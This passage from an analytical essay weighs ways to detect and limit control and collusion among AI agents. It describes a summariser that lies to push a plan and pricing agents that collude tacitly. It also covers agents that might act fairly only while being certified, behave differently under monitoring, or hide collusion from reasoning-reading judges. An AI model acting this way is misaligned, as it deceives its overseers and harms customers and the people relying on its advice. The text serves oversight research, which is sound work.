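Counting the copies as one actor restores the original results, a centrality of 1 and an effect of 0.868. This is reasonable because rewriting the copies' shared instructions changes all three recommendations. But an honest summariser that always identifies the better plan gets the same scores as one trying to get X adopted.

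### Telling expertise from manipulation

The coin-toss experiment from the causal view still works on the three copies if one toss determines all their recommendations, and it then measures an effect of 0.868. If the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each copy, each has an average effect of only about 0.35. The experiment is valid only if the workers don't notice the change. It also can't distinguish an honest summariser from a dishonest one, because it replaces what the summariser would have said.

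Giving the workers the reports in a random sample of decisions comes closer. The inspector can then judge the choices they make with only a summary against the choices they make with the reports. This assumes that the workers read the reports and evaluate them well.

Suppose they do, and the reports favour each plan half the time. The team then chooses the better plan in about 93 per cent of decisions with an honest summariser, and in 50 per cent with a partisan one that always recommends X. If the reports favour X nine times in ten, however, the figures are 96 and 88 per cent, so the partisan looks almost as good as the honest summariser.

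The inspector should therefore concentrate on cases where the summariser's aims differ from the workers'. When the reports favour Y, the team chooses X with probability 0.972 if the summariser is a partisan of X, and with probability 0.104 if it is honest. To select such cases, the inspector needs some idea of the summariser's aims. If the summariser lies in one such case in ten, the inspector must check 29 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one lie.

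All these tests assume that agents behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on agents that set prices, warns that an agent might recognise a certification test, compete fairly during it and collude afterwards. It compares this danger to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The paper recommends keeping tests off the public internet and replacing them often. It also suggests examining a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, since its written reasoning may not show this.

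The requirement to count unused control also conflicts with the requirement to exempt expertise, because an honest summariser that nobody can check could still mislead the workers. Letting two of the three workers read the reports, as in the earlier example, would exempt experts whose mistakes others can catch, but not experts whom others have to trust.

### Coordination without commands or messages

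Agents could also respond to a hierarchy limit by coordinating as equals. In *tacit collusion*, competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each learns from the others' behaviour that undercutting them is unprofitable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

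*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports similar behaviour in a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. Two copies set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each unit cost them $1, competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.93. The paper measures collusion by

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

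where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit if the firms set prices as a monopolist would. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 if the firms achieve the full monopoly profit.

When prompted only to maximise profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average and Δ was 0.44. An explicit instruction to collude raised Δ to 0.61. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered it to 0.19, but the average price rose to $1.90, so customers were worse off too. The paper attributes this to less rational pricing and reports that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

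Δ fell to 0.28 when the agents were told that their behaviour would be monitored. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the agents behaved differently when they expected monitoring.

The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they did. The researchers could move Δ from 0.01 to 0.78 by adjusting the model's internal activity, but another copy of the model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Seven judge models also failed to track the change. An inspector who wants to detect collusion therefore has to look at prices and profits.

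Tacit collusion may be easier to disrupt in larger and more varied markets. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22 per cent with two patient language-model agents, which value future profits highly, and by 36 per cent with three, but by only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the rise to 10 per cent, and pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination.

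Inspectors can also look for collusion in teams that are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how far some members depart from the team's objective, and distinguishes attempts to collude from their effects. Inspectors can apply this standard without finding a leader, but only if the team has a well-defined common objective.

Two sellers that collude tacitly have no command links, and neither can set the other's price. A causal test might find that each responds to the other, which would rank neither higher. If they are copies of one model, an inspector might count them as a single actor with a monopoly, but sellers built on different models can also collude. The sellers really are equals, so a definition of hierarchy isn't defective for failing to rank them. But a group could satisfy any of the five views and still have great power over everyone outside it, so preventing that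 would require a separate limit on what agents can do together.

### The case for several layers

The best argument for a fixed definition is that it can work even if operators can evade it, as long as evasion takes more resources than giving up control. Suppose the operator of the summariser's team would spend up to 10 units of resources to pass. Splitting S into copies takes 1 unit, letting two workers read the reports takes 3, and commissioning three separately built summarisers that all favour X takes 8. If the rule only caps the number of agents that S can advise, the operator will split S. If it also counts copies as one actor, the operator will let the workers read the reports, because that is now the easiest way to pass. This reduces S's control, even though the operator could still evade the rule with 8 units.

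A layered definition could combine the views so that each makes up for another's weaknesses. An inspector would start with the formal rights that software enforces, which are easy to check. The inspector would then group agents that have the same instructions, or whose instructions one party can rewrite, and count each group as a unit. For important decisions, the inspector would test groups of agents jointly and plant false recommendations. An investigator could still act against arrangements that passed all these checks. Most teams would need only the easy checks, so it would be practical to run the harder tests where they are needed.

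The rule's author also has some choice over what to reveal. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that publishing part of a rule can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. A regulator might announce that it tests groups of advisers without saying which groups.

The rule-setter could also choose its rules at random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that a random rule can sometimes classify more accurately than any fixed one. But after people have adapted, the rule-setter may do better by using a different rule from the one it promised, so it needs a way to commit to the promised rule.

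### The case against any fixed definition

The argument for layers depends on costs that may fall. A French company needs lawyers and accountants to split itself up, while an operator can start a copy of an agent almost for free. If AI systems make it cheap to build different models, commissioning three biased summarisers could soon cost less than letting the workers read the reports. The same rule that had encouraged real change would then encourage evasion.

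It is also difficult to find the best rule for people who adapt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. A good rule may still be possible, since a rule can be useful without being the best, and the cases that matter may be easier. But most such models assume that each person adapts alone, as *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) points out, whereas copies of an agent can adapt together.

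Secrecy is an unreliable solution. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers a rule-setter that hides its rule and so doesn't know what others believe the rule is. If it assumes they will respond as though they knew the real rule, it can choose a bad rule.

The most serious objection is that tests may not reveal which agents will later be dishonest. One summariser might always be honest, while another is honest only until a particular decision that affects its goals. Before that decision, both give the same answers in every test, so a fixed definition based on those answers must either restrict the honest summariser or let the other one continue.

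An investigator who judges each case has the same problem, since judgement can't find a difference that isn't in the evidence. But the investigator can look for a new kind of evidence when something seems wrong, which a fixed definition doesn't allow. Investors came to treat the Federal Reserve's presumptions as exact limits, which suggests that this freedom is hard to preserve.

Defenders of layers can answer that a limit needn't distinguish the two summarisers if it makes a lie ineffective. Such a limit works when enough workers can check the reports. If the reports are too long or too technical for anyone else to check, the team must either give up some of the summariser's expertise or accept the risk that it will lie.
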